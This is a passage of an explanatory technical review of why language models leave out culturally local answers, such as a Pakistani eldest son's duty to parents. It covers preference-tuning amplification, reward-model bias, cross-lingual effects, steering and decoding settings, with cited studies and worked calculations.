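Repeated sampling misses rare answers because each attempt is independent. If a model mentions the eldest son in 5% of its replies, at least one of four separate replies will mention him only about 19% of the time. Zhang and colleagues propose negatively-correlated sampling instead, in which one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by telling a model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" in a single reply. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%. The prompt didn't mention either value, so the models could evidently produce these perspectives but often left them out by default.

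The researchers then tested whether the wider choice of answers helps training. They took prompts from PRISM, a dataset of ratings by 1,500 people in 75 countries, and prepared three sets of candidate answers: repeated samples from a single model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from a single model. GPT-4o picked whichever answer was closer to a chosen value, such as traditional values, and the researchers trained Llama models on its choices.

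The trained models expressed the chosen value more strongly than the untrained ones only about half the time with either ordinary set, which is close to chance. They did so about 70% to 90% of the time with negatively-correlated sampling. Prompting one model to vary its answers was therefore more useful than sampling 21 models separately.

GPT-4o both picked the training answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows only that a model can learn a preference when the candidate answers vary. It can't show whether real traditional users would be happier or whether the extra answers were accurate. A model told to be diverse might produce a caricature of an Indian family, and GPT-4o could still correctly label it as traditional. People from the place being described should check a sample of the answers before raters see them.

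Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For the first reply in each conversation, raters saw three varied answers and one ordinary Llama answer. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people rated the same answers, so researchers can see how raters disagreed as well as which answer won. Raters explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, which could help researchers tell a dislike of the eldest son's duty from a dislike of clumsy writing. The dataset is a large improvement, but none of its five countries is in Africa, the Middle East or East Asia.

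In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, standard preference datasets hardly changed a model's stances, but datasets in which the chosen and rejected answers expressed clearly different values could override the stances that instruction tuning had set. When tracing an omission, it therefore helps to read some of the rejected answers as well. If neither the chosen nor the rejected answers mention the eldest son, the raters had no chance to express a preference about including him.

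### How training combines the ratings

When raters disagree, standard preference tuning can turn a modest majority among them into near-unanimity in the model's outputs. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove this for an idealised case in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*.

Suppose a share p of raters prefers the open-conversation answer to the eldest-son answer. Under the usual formula for reward models, the scores that fit these ratings best differ by

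gap = log(p / (1 − p)).

Training the main model then maximises

average score − β × distance from the reference model,

where the reference model is usually the instruction-tuned version, the distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily the distance counts. The best possible solution gives each answer a probability proportional to

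reference probability × e^(score / β).

Dividing the probability of one answer by that of the other gives

new odds = reference odds × e^(gap / β) = reference odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

Developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, training raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. The results below assume that the reference model gives both answers the same probability.

| Raters' split | Score gap | Odds after tuning | Minority answer's share |
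|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 0.20 | 7.4 to 1 | 12% |
| 70/30 | 0.85 | 4,800 to 1 | 0.02% |
| 80/20 | 1.39 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.0001% |

Tuning turns a 55/45 split among raters, which most people would call a disagreement, into about 88/12, and an 80/20 split into about a million to one. The reference model can partly offset this. If it were 7.4 times as likely to give the eldest-son answer as the alternative, a 55/45 vote against that answer would leave the two equally likely. But the reference model is more likely to lean towards the majority answer already, in which case its odds and those from tuning multiply.

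#### How far the result applies

The derivation assumes that the raters choose between just two answers, that the reward model fits their choices perfectly, and that training reaches the best possible solution. A version for more answers also requires everyone's preferences to fit a single set of scores. Real training usually stops earlier, and a real reward model's scores for questions that nobody rated are only estimates. The exact odds are therefore not a forecast for any particular assistant. The majority is a majority of the raters, whose view may be a minority one worldwide.

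Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested amplification in practice. They took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They built 11 training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and trained three base models on them in five ways. On questions that the training set covered, every method made the models' answers more lopsided than the set itself. On other questions, the answers also moved towards the larger group, but less.

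Instruction tuning alone also amplified the majority, although the argument about β doesn't apply to it, so amplification must have at least one cause besides the one Slocum and colleagues identified. Amplification was weakest when training ended with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores several sampled answers against each other. When the models reasoned before answering, their answers came close to the proportions in the training set.

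The same experiments show that balanced ratings don't always remove an existing lean. A second round of instruction tuning on evenly split examples made the models even-handed again, but DPO on such examples left them close to where they had started, and a strongly one-sided model needed a clear majority of opposing examples. So a developer can't show that a model is balanced just by showing that its latest preference data are. All the groups in these experiments were American, so the amount of amplification could differ for opinions that vary by country.

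#### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues also propose a remedy, Soft Preference Learning. In standard tuning, β does two jobs, since it controls both how closely the model follows the reference and how varied its answers are. Soft Preference Learning separates the two and controls variety with its own setting, α. The best solution then gives each answer a probability proportional to

(reference probability)^(β/α) × p^(1/α),

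where p is the share of raters who prefer that answer. When α equals β, this is ordinary preference tuning. When α is 1 and the reference probabilities are equal, an 80/20 split among raters remains 80/20 in the model. At 0.5 it becomes 94/6.

The researchers tested Soft Preference Learning on Mistral-7B, a small open model, using Anthropic's 2022 ratings. They compared it with ordinary DPO at higher temperatures on nine combinations of a quality measure and a variety measure. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off on all nine, and on six it also beat other sampling methods, such as top-p. Quality still fell as variety rose, and the best results came from settings well short of full proportionality. Raters in that dataset disagreed 37% of the time, and one reason full proportionality did worse may be that some of this disagreement is error, which a model shouldn't reproduce.

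Proportional answers also might not reach the right people. Suppose all the raters who favour the eldest son live in Pakistan and make up 20% of the total. A proportional model would give the eldest-son answer to one user in five, chosen at random, so most Pakistani users wouldn't see it and some Canadians would. An answer that covers both views, or one that accounts for where the user lives, would serve both groups better.

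#### Which voting rule the training resembles

With more than two answers, the result also depends on which other answers the raters see. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, an ideal reward model ranks answers as the Borda count does, an 18th-century voting method. An answer's Borda score is the average share of raters who prefer it to another candidate drawn at random. The method favours answers that many people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate, so the eldest-son answer could easily lose to a bland one that nobody minds.

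Borda scores also change when the candidates include near-copies of the same answer. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the eldest-son answer to the open-conversation answer, 70% prefer the eldest-son answer to the public-services answer, and 80% prefer the open-conversation answer to the public-services answer. The eldest-son answer wins with a score of (60 + 70)/2 = 65, against (40 + 80)/2 = 60 for the open-conversation answer. If the model that generates the candidates writes the public-services answer in three slightly different ways, the open-conversation answer wins with (40 + 3 × 80)/4 = 70, against (60 + 3 × 70)/4 = 67.5 for the eldest-son answer, even though no rater's preferences have changed. Language models repeat themselves a lot, so developers should merge near-copies before collecting ratings.

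Many developers reduce the ratings for each pair of answers to a majority vote before training. This amounts to using the Copeland rule, a voting method that counts how many head-to-head contests an answer wins. A 51% majority then counts as much as a 95% one, so the final scores don't reflect how close each vote was.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee et al., 2026) argues that picking a single winning answer discards others that people would have been happy with. For example, some Malaysians would date their country's independence to 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others to 1963, when Malaysia formed. The researchers had 20 Malaysians judge three AI-written answers to each of 107 prompts about local issues. Three people rated each prompt and could accept as many answers as they liked. For 79% of the prompts, two or more answers were each accepted by at least two of the three raters,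 so keeping only the winner would have discarded an answer with majority support.

That figure is less striking than it sounds, because the raters accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had done so at random, about 80% of the prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The count shows that people often accept several answers, which is a good reason not to force them to choose one, but it doesn't show that those answers reflect different Malaysian cultures. The raters' written reasons are better evidence for that, though 20 people can't represent the country.

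### What tuning changed in real models

In an influential early study of what tuning does to released models, Ryan and colleagues compared two base models from 2023, Llama 2 and Mistral, with four chat models built on them. All six are long out of date, but the study separates several effects that people often lump together.

One test gave models transcripts of a guessing game between speakers of American, Indian or Nigerian English and asked them to work out the secret word from the players' hints. The base models did about equally badly with all three dialects. Instruction tuning helped with all of them, but unequally. One version of Mistral improved by 29 percentage points on American English, 20 on Nigerian English and 15 on Indian English. The gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17. Preference tuning changed much less, so the example answers used for instruction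 tuning are the more likely cause.

The models' opinions also moved towards American ones. On 245 survey questions, Llama 2's answers were 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerians' than to Americans' before tuning, and 3.5 points closer to Americans' afterwards. All the models' agreement with Jordan, China and Nigeria fell relative to their agreement with the United States, but their agreement with Brazil, Germany and Australia did not. The shifts are small and this type of test is sensitive to wording, but all four chat models shifted in the same direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The results for facts are more mixed. In LocQA's comparison of base and tuned models, the tuned models were more biased towards the US but treated smaller countries more fairly.

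Tuning also improved the models' skills in other languages. On a reading test in nine languages, many scores rose significantly and none fell significantly. Tülu 2, one of the chat models, improved in all nine. Its developers meant to use English examples, but 13% were in other languages. By contrast, Zephyr, whose examples were 99.9% English, got worse at finding answers in a passage in six of the nine languages. All four chat models got worse at that task in Bengali, and Tülu's data contained just 71 Bengali examples. A fairly small amount of text in other languages can apparently help a lot at this stage, and it doesn't seem to harm the model's English much, since Tülu's reading score improved most in English.

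### When a reward model is biased

Ryan and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Starling, another of the four chat models. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. On average, it scored the United States above every other country except Morocco. Its ranking closely matched Americans' opinions of foreign countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93.

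Starling's ranking of countries had little in common with the reward model's and stayed close to that of Mistral, its base model. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions about countries rarely came up during tuning, so the reward model's ratings of countries had no chance to influence Starling. Before attributing the eldest son's omission to a reward model, a developer should therefore search the tuning prompts for questions about caring for parents. If there are none, the reward model's ratings of answers that mention him probably had little effect.

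The reward model's bias may not come from the raters either. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma and found that the two families favoured systematically different values. The difference remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same ratings, and they traced it to the word probabilities of the base models. A developer could recruit a balanced panel of raters and still get a biased reward model. A good check is to train a second reward model on the same ratings from a different base model. If only one of the two marks down the eldest son, the raters probably aren't the reason.

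*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with the survey answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models' scores were closest to the opinions of Southerners and people with less formal education, not the educated, liberal Americans that people tend to suspect. The seven models ranked the groups fairly consistently, with an average correlation of 0.67, although the ranking of citizens against non-citizens was almost random. Telling the models which group to answer for didn't remove the bias. The survey covers only Americans, so the comparison can't show which countries the models favour, but it does show that "American" is too broad a label for a reward model's leanings.

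### Tuning in English, answering in Italian

Even if most ratings are in English, they may affect answers in other languages, at least related ones. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) used DPO to move two small models to the left or right with statements from English-language party manifestos. They then asked the models about European political issues in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. Opinions shifted by nearly the same amount in all five languages. The models' opinions also differed little between languages before the tuning, even though voters in these countries differ.

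An Italian user may therefore get answers shaped by the choices of raters in Ohio. Collecting ratings in Italian may not fix this on its own, because those ratings could also shift the English answers, and the larger set of English ratings could cancel out the Italian ones. Weeber and colleagues couldn't test this because they tuned only in English.

Their result may not extend to Urdu or Swahili, because the five languages in their study are all European and have a great deal of text online. An earlier study of twelve Western and non-Western languages, which Weeber and colleagues discuss, found that cultural differences between languages survived further training, especially when that training used several languages. A developer can check a particular system by asking the same open questions in each language before and after tuning. If the Urdu answers stop mentioning the eldest son after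 a round of English ratings, those ratings are the likely cause, even if no Urdu speakers took part in them.

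## Tracing an omission to inductive bias and the way answers are generated

An assistant can leave out the eldest son even though its training text describes him and raters never penalized answers that mentioned him. The cause is then either how the model uses what it has learned or how the system turns the model's probabilities into an answer. The deciding test is to ask the same question with and without the user's location. If the eldest son appears only after the user adds "I live in Lahore", the model had learned about him but did not use that information in the first answer.

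### The gap between asking with and without a place

Veselovsky and colleagues turned this test into a measurement. Their pumpkin example came from research on Japanese people learning English, who often say pumpkins are green but switch to orange when asked about America. GPT-4o's mistake in Japanese was the reverse of this pattern.

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Gemma and Aya, in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. They showed each model the two possible answers in both orders. The explicit-implicit localization gap is

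gap = P(local answer | question in English with "I live in [country]") − P(local answer | question in the local language with no country)

The largest gap, the 68 points in Bengali mentioned earlier, was for a small Aya model. The gap was 35 points for a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and 22 for one with 27 billion.

The formula changes the language and the place at the same time, so a large gap can have two causes. Suppose a model gives the local answer this often:

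| | No place named | Place named |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 90% |
| Bengali | 40% | 60% |

The gap is 90 − 40 = 50 points. Naming the place in Bengali closes only 20 of them. The other 30 come from the model's weaker Bengali, which information about the user's location won't fix, so all four cells are worth filling in.

GPT-4o's scores need careful interpretation because the model declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names when nothing indicated a place.

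Putting a single local word before the question, such as a dish, a currency or a city, shrank the gap dramatically in every language, so the user doesn't have to name the country. More surprisingly, naming the United States helped too. One Gemma model gave the American answer to about 60% of the English questions without added context, and to about 90% after "I live in the United States". Its default answers therefore came from a mixture of places and leaned American, at least on these questions.

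As mentioned earlier, naming the country makes stories more stereotyped and more alike. Across 24 story prompts, the average similarity between stories rose modestly, from 0.337 to 0.368 for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 0.317 to 0.324 for GPT-4o. A positive result on the test shows that the model has learned something about Lahore, but what it learned may be a cliché, so someone from Lahore should read the answer.

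### Finding the local answer inside the model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates long lists of numbers called activations. Activation patching shows which layers affect a given behaviour. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies the activations at one layer from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second answer changes.

Veselovsky and colleagues copied activations in the smaller Gemma model, which has 42 layers, from a prompt that said where the user lived to one that didn't. This could make the model give the local answer to the second prompt. The effect was concentrated between about layers 23 and 30. Copying from a prompt that was only in the local language had a weaker effect at the same layers, so the language and the country name seem to work through the same part of the model.

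The researchers then built steering vectors by averaging the activations for prompts with "I live in Turkey" and subtracting the average for prompts without it. They added the difference to the model's activations while it answered a question that named no country. On questions about cities, this raised the share of local answers from 43% to as much as 80%. On CulturalBench, an existing set of questions about customs, it raised the share only from 75% to 78%. Naming the country instead raised the shares to 100% and 86%.

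Steering largely avoided the drawbacks of naming the country, though. The steered stories were nearly as varied as the default ones, and an AI judge rated them less stereotyped and more faithful to the culture than stories from prompts that named the country. A vector made from questions about first names also worked on questions about cities. Even a vector averaged from other countries raised Turkish answers from 56% to 68%. That vector might simply represent "not American", but the improvement was similar when the options came from several countries.

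In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined the same Gemma model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks its activations into features that each tend to respond to one recognisable subject. One feature responded to olives and olive oil and was active for Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. The researchers built a feature profile for each of 22 countries and gave the model creative writing prompts that named no place. About 33% of the responses were closest to the profile of the United States and 27% to that of the United Kingdom.

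The 60% total probably overstates the lean. England, Scotland, Ireland, Canada and Australia also had profiles, so almost a third of the options were English-speaking, and even a response in English with no local detail had to be matched to the closest profile. No country in South America or sub-Saharan Africa had a profile.

Khanuja and colleagues also steered the model with these profiles and compared the results with what it wrote when they named the country. Two AI judges found the steered text more faithful to the culture in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%, and it also contained rarer details. This comparison favours steering somewhat, because the researchers chose the steering strength for each country partly by whether it beat naming the country. Even with that advantage, steering alone lost more often than it won for Egypt and Israel, but it won 19 of 25 comparisons for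 Thailand. The model evidently had unused knowledge about Thailand, so a developer who sees few Thai details in its default answers can't conclude that the training text lacked them.

### Why a model leaves knowledge unused

#### Frequent answers outweigh rare ones

A model can lean towards one country simply by predicting text well. When a question names no place, the best prediction is

P(answer) = sum over all places of P(place) × P(answer | place)

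where P(place) is how likely it is that such a question comes from that place, judging by the training text. If 60% of the pages about calling an ambulance are American, 911 gets at least 60%. Naming a place raises its probability to nearly 100%, and a word like "taka" does almost the same for Bangladesh. This would explain why a single word helps so much, and why naming the United States helps in English. It also fits the finding that larger countries do better in LocQA, and MEMOED's finding that models give most cultures the foods and clothes that are common in the corpus.

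Models can also default to a frequent answer when the question does name the culture. Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, tested 18 open models on figures from ten mythologies, such as the Egyptian sun god. When the models had to pick the right name from ten options, 49% of their wrong answers about Roman figures were the Greek counterpart. If the mistakes had been spread evenly across the nine wrong options, that share would have been about 11%.

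The study claims more broadly that models represent the culture correctly but fail to produce the name. A simple classifier that read the models' activations identified the culture 79% of the time on average. The models picked the right name 67% of the time when given options, but produced it only 26% of the time without them.

However, the classifier worked on sentences that already contained the name, and the spelling of the name alone was enough to get 60% right. For both people and models, recognising that Ukko is Finnish is much easier than recalling Ukko when asked for the Finnish sky god. There's also little evidence that famous names usually displace the right ones. When a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its wrong answers agreed on their first word only 1.1% of the time, so it was mostly guessing. The result for Rome and Greece is convincing, but the other results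 could be due to ordinary weak recall.

#### Internal representations close to English

Good prediction doesn't explain why the gap persists in other languages. A question in Turkish very probably comes from Turkey, so the language should work almost as well as the country's name. But the Gemma model chose the local answer for Turkey 56% of the time without the country's name and 91% of the time with it, so something must weaken the clue that the language provides.

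One possible cause is that models process other languages partly through representations close to English. The evidence comes mainly from the logit lens, a method that converts the activations in a middle layer into words as if that layer were the last. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) applied it to Meta's Llama 2 models and found English words in the middle layers when the prompts were in other languages. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model's concepts are biased towards English, and probably not that the model literally translates the question first.

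*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) extended the method to whole sentences. When Llama 3.1 wrote in French about a boat on a lake, the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in its middle layers, but no English equivalents appeared for grammatical words such as "du" and "le". For Mandarin, 71% of the words that Google's Gemma 2 generated passed through English in this way, compared with 41% for Aya 23, a model trained on 23 languages. Steering a model towards a topic worked best with vectors made from English sentences, even when the output was in another language.

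None of this shows that the models take on American views. The words "son" and "duty" also appear in Pakistani newspapers written in English, so a representation close to English could still reflect a Pakistani view. Training on more languages also doesn't guarantee local answers, since the largest gap Veselovsky and colleagues found was in a small multilingual Aya model.

*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) tracked answers through the layers of a small Llama 3.1 model. Answers typical of the country associated with the question's language surged at around layers 22 to 25 of 32, and the model also leaned strongly towards the United States. The question's language therefore still has some effect late in the process, though a representation close to English may weaken that effect.

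#### Transfer between languages

Developers often want a model's languages to share knowledge. If the model learned in English what percentage of the body is water, it should be able to answer that question in Korean. But when asked for the emergency number, it should give different answers in the two languages. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) tested whether methods that improve answers to the first kind of question harm answers to the second.

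They started from one base model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, and applied four methods that bring its languages closer together. They then measured two changes in accuracy across Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic:

- Transfer = change on academic questions that have the same answer everywhere
- Localization = change on questions about everyday life whose answer depends on the country, with the country's name removed

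All four methods improved transfer on average and reduced localization. Cross-lingual optimization, which trains the model to match the language of each question, raised transfer by 1.9 percentage points and lowered localization by 3.4. Ordinary instruction tuning on translated English examples raised transfer by only 0.9 points but reduced localization the least. As training went on, the models also more often chose British or American answers to questions in other languages.

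This is some of the best evidence for any mechanism in this section, because the researchers changed the model and measured a decline in local answers. The effects are small, though, and come from multiple-choice questions and a single base model.

Some of the local knowledge remained. Adding a steering vector for local answers at a middle layer of the instruction-tuned model raised its accuracy on the local questions from 46.9% to 48.1% but slightly reduced transfer. A similar vector at layer 28 of 48 helped with local questions without reducing transfer. The models that had gone through the strongest methods recovered less. Han and colleagues conclude that some cultural knowledge was permanently lost, but a single vector's failure to recover it doesn't prove this. Naming the country in the question would be a useful further check.

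Training for general skill can do similar harm, even when developers aren't trying to merge languages. In *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, Yamamoto, Kumon and Bollegala (2025) traced cultural understanding to less than 1% of a model's neurons, the small units that make up its layers. Training on standard language-understanding tests could weaken that understanding when it updated parts of the model containing many of these neurons. Developers should therefore rerun regional tests after every round of training, even those unrelated to culture.

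### From probabilities to one answer

Even if the model gives the eldest son a reasonable probability, decoding can leave him out of the answer. The table below shows how different settings affect four complete answers. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely answer. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

| Answer | Model's probability | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Top-p 0.9 | Temperature 2 |
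|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have an open conversation | 60% | 100% | 83% | 63% | 43% |
| The children share the work | 25% | 0% | 14% | 26% | 28% |
| Public services step in | 10% | 0% | 2% | 11% | 17% |
| The eldest son and his wife | 5% | 0% | 0.6% | 0% | 12% |

At a temperature of 0.5, about one user in 175 would read about the eldest son. With greedy decoding or top-p, nobody would.

A viewpoint spans several tokens, though, and an answer that ends with the eldest son may start with the same words as one that recommends an open conversation. Suppose that reaching the eldest son takes three successive choices, each with a probability of 37% against a single alternative. The overall probability is still about 5%, but a temperature of 0.5 now cuts it to 1.7% instead of 0.6%, and a top-p of 0.9 doesn't exclude the answer, because both options survive at every step. It is therefore impossible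 to tell from the settings alone which views a system drops. Someone has to collect a few hundred answers at the settings users get and count how often each view appears.

#### More randomness, same values

Raising the temperature often does little to vary the views and values in a model's answers. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked reasoning models each question 15 times and measured how evenly the answers were spread, on a scale from 0 to 100. The questions covered everyday cultural knowledge and values from the World Values Survey. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 changed the scores of three Qwen3 models by between −1.0 and +3.5 points. A DeepSeek model's score on values rose more, by 7.8 points.

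Making the models reason in a different language each time, while still answering in English, raised the scores on values by 10 to 21 points. For the largest Qwen3 model, asking for novel answers raised them slightly more. The measure doesn't check whether anyone holds the views, so a wider spread isn't necessarily more accurate. But the comparison shows that the models could give answers that a higher temperature rarely brought out. This fits the Community Alignment finding from asking for four varied answers at once.

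Some models give one option such a high probability that no available setting makes a difference. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked instruction-tuned models to choose evenly between options and got the same option more than 94% of the time. In some cases the favoured option led by more than 14 units in logits, the log-scale scores that are divided by the temperature. A lead of 14 gives odds of about 1.2 million to 1 at a temperature of 1, and still about 1,100 to 1 at a temperature of 2.

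Choices of place can be nearly as narrow. When Google's Gemma 3 named a city, it chose one of the same four 75% of the time, according to *training language models for controlled stochasticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

### A taste for familiar text

Tuning can narrow a model's answers much as a low temperature does, even if no rater objects to the rarer views. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute this to typicality bias, their term for raters' tendency to prefer text that feels familiar. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, the answer that a base model rated as more probable tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness.

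They model a rating as the answer's true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability in the base model, so α measures the taste for familiar text. If β is the setting that keeps the tuned model close to the base model, the ideal result of tuning gives each answer a probability proportional to

(base probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(usefulness/β)

When the answers are equally useful, only the first part matters. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, which has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5. The four answers go from 60, 25, 10 and 5% to 83, 14, 2 and 0.6% without any change to the temperature setting. If the system also uses a temperature of 0.5, the least likely answer, the eldest son, falls to about 0.005%, or one in 20,000.

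This adds to the amplification of majorities, in which the losing answer has fewer supporters. Even if raters are evenly split on the duty itself, they might favour the answer that reads more like what they are used to.

There is good evidence that raters reward probable text, but familiarity may not be the only reason. Probable text may also be clearer or better organised, which a rating for correctness doesn't capture. The study also didn't compare regions. A rater in Lahore may find the eldest son familiar, so the bias could favour him if enough of the raters came from there.

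Tuning of this kind hides alternatives without deleting them. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked for a US state, models kept giving California and Texas. When asked for several states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave figures that closely matched how often each state appears in an open training corpus. Asking this way helps reveal what a model has left unused, but an answer that perfectly matched the corpus would still favour the places people write about most.

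### The same omission from every assistant

A user who suspects an omission might ask a second assistant, but that helps only if the two assistants fail in different ways. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and scored how similar the replies were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. For the 25 models they describe in detail, a model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Replies from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek's V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which come from companies in different countries, scored 0.81.

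Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these numbers lack a fair comparison. Two replies to the same request share a topic and a format, so they look similar even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with clearly different ideas also scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. Nobody has compared it with how similar replies written by people would be.

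In the best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind*, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their replies seemed to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models. The river appeared in about 80% of replies, and many other metaphors, including sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers, appeared less often. Time also drew some of the least varied replies of the 12 topics they tried.

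Much of the variety came from replies that offered several metaphors. Counting every metaphor, the replies were as varied as if they had drawn evenly on about 6.2 metaphors, but this figure fell to 1.9 for replies that gave only one. If answers about ageing parents follow the same pattern, an assistant that lists several views will mention the eldest son far more often than an assistant that gives only one.

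The two teams also disagree about remedies. Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with a decoding method designed to add variety, and 61% of the similarity scores were still above 0.8. They see this as a reason to change training as well. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this decoding method may not work, and found that changing the prompt reliably made replies more varied. For someone tracing an omission, agreement between assistants is weak evidence that nothing is missing. Asking one assistant for other views is probably a better check than asking five assistants the same question.

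### What inductive bias explains

To show that inductive bias causes an omission, researchers would have to give two different learners the same text and ratings and find that they leave out different things. Two experiments come close. In *MAPLE*, described earlier, models learned from the same news, but the one with three billion parameters linked places to the right answers more than three times as often as the one with one billion. In the experiments by Han and colleagues, cross-lingual optimization damaged local answers more than instruction tuning did, although both used the same translated examples. A model's size and training goal can therefore cause local answers to go missing even when the data stay the same.

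Neither experiment shows a built-in pull towards the United States. As an explanation for such a pull, "inductive bias" is mostly a name for whatever the data and tuning haven't yet explained. In LocQA, for example, the number of speakers explains less than half of the variation between locales, but the rest could come from wealth, filters or ratings as easily as from how the model learns. The lean towards Japan appeared mainly during instruction tuning, which points to the example answers rather than a quirk of how models learn.

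A developer could test for inductive bias by training a small model several times on American and Ghanaian pages about the same subjects, first with equal numbers, then with nine times as many American pages, and then with nine times as many Ghanaian pages. If the default answers follow the proportions, the text explains them. If the answers are more lopsided than the text in both directions, the learner or the decoding amplifies whatever is common. If American answers are more frequent even when the numbers are equal, the pages may differ in some other way, such as length or style, and the developer should rule that out before attributing the result to the learner. Without such a test, it's more accurate to report that the model has the knowledge and doesn't use it, and that the cause is unknown.

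## What the user's language, stated preferences and search results change

Outsiders can rarely inspect a company's training text or preference ratings, but anyone can change the request and see whether the answer changes. A tester in Lahore can ask about ageing parents in Urdu instead of English, say where she lives, ask for a two-sentence answer, or switch off memory and web search. If the answer mentions the eldest son after only one of these changes, that factor was at least part of the reason the original answer left him out.

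### The language of the question

When asked for opinions in a language such as Arabic, recent models mostly don't give answers suited to its speakers. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models in seven languages, covering 13 countries. They first asked each model in English with no country named, and measured how far its answers were from those of people in each country. Then they asked again in four ways, all in the local language. The table shows how much of the original distance each way closed on average. A minus sign means the answers moved further away.

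| | Language only | "The user is from this country" | "Answer as a person from this country" | "Predict how a person from this country would answer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −11% | −2% | 6% | 11% |

Changing only the language changed the answers, but didn't reliably bring them closer to those of people who speak it. The percentages look low partly because a single answer can't match the spread of opinion in a country, so no prompt could eliminate the difference entirely.

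The direction of the change also depends on the model. Jeripity Venkata tested the effect of language alone by asking for advice in English and in the local language, naming the user's country both times. On a five-point scale, the local language made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice about 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini 2.5 Flash's about 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no clear difference. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) is more encouraging. It found that models resembled American respondents more closely, but that asking in Chinese reduced this tendency.

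For facts, the language often doesn't settle the place either, as the 20 Spanish-speaking locales in *Location Not Found* showed.

### Naming a country

Cultural prompting means telling a model which country or culture to answer for. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested it on eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and six countries. They used a 24-question survey by the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, which scores countries on six dimensions such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. They gave each model the survey 50 times with no country named and 50 times for each country, then added up the differences between the model's six scores and the country's.

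When the prompt named no country, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were closest to Iran, and Mistral Large wasn't close to any of the six countries. Naming the country reduced the total distance for seven models. The total fell 24% for DeepSeek-V3.1, from 1,037 to 792, but rose about 38% for Llama 3.1. (Luther and Brown give these changes as 31% and 27% because they divided by the total after prompting.) Llama had started out fairly close to Iran, India and France, so those distances had less room to shrink and more room to grow.

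Across the eight models, the distance fell by 22% for India, 19% for Japan, 17% for China and 13% for the United States. Japan and China had started the furthest away, and no model got very close to China, including the two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The distance rose by 4% for Iran and 14% for France. All eight models ended up closer to the United States than to France when told to be French.

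The French result is striking, but it may depend on only a few questions. Hofstede's formula for individualism, for example, is

35 × (m04 − m01) + 35 × (m09 − m06) + a constant

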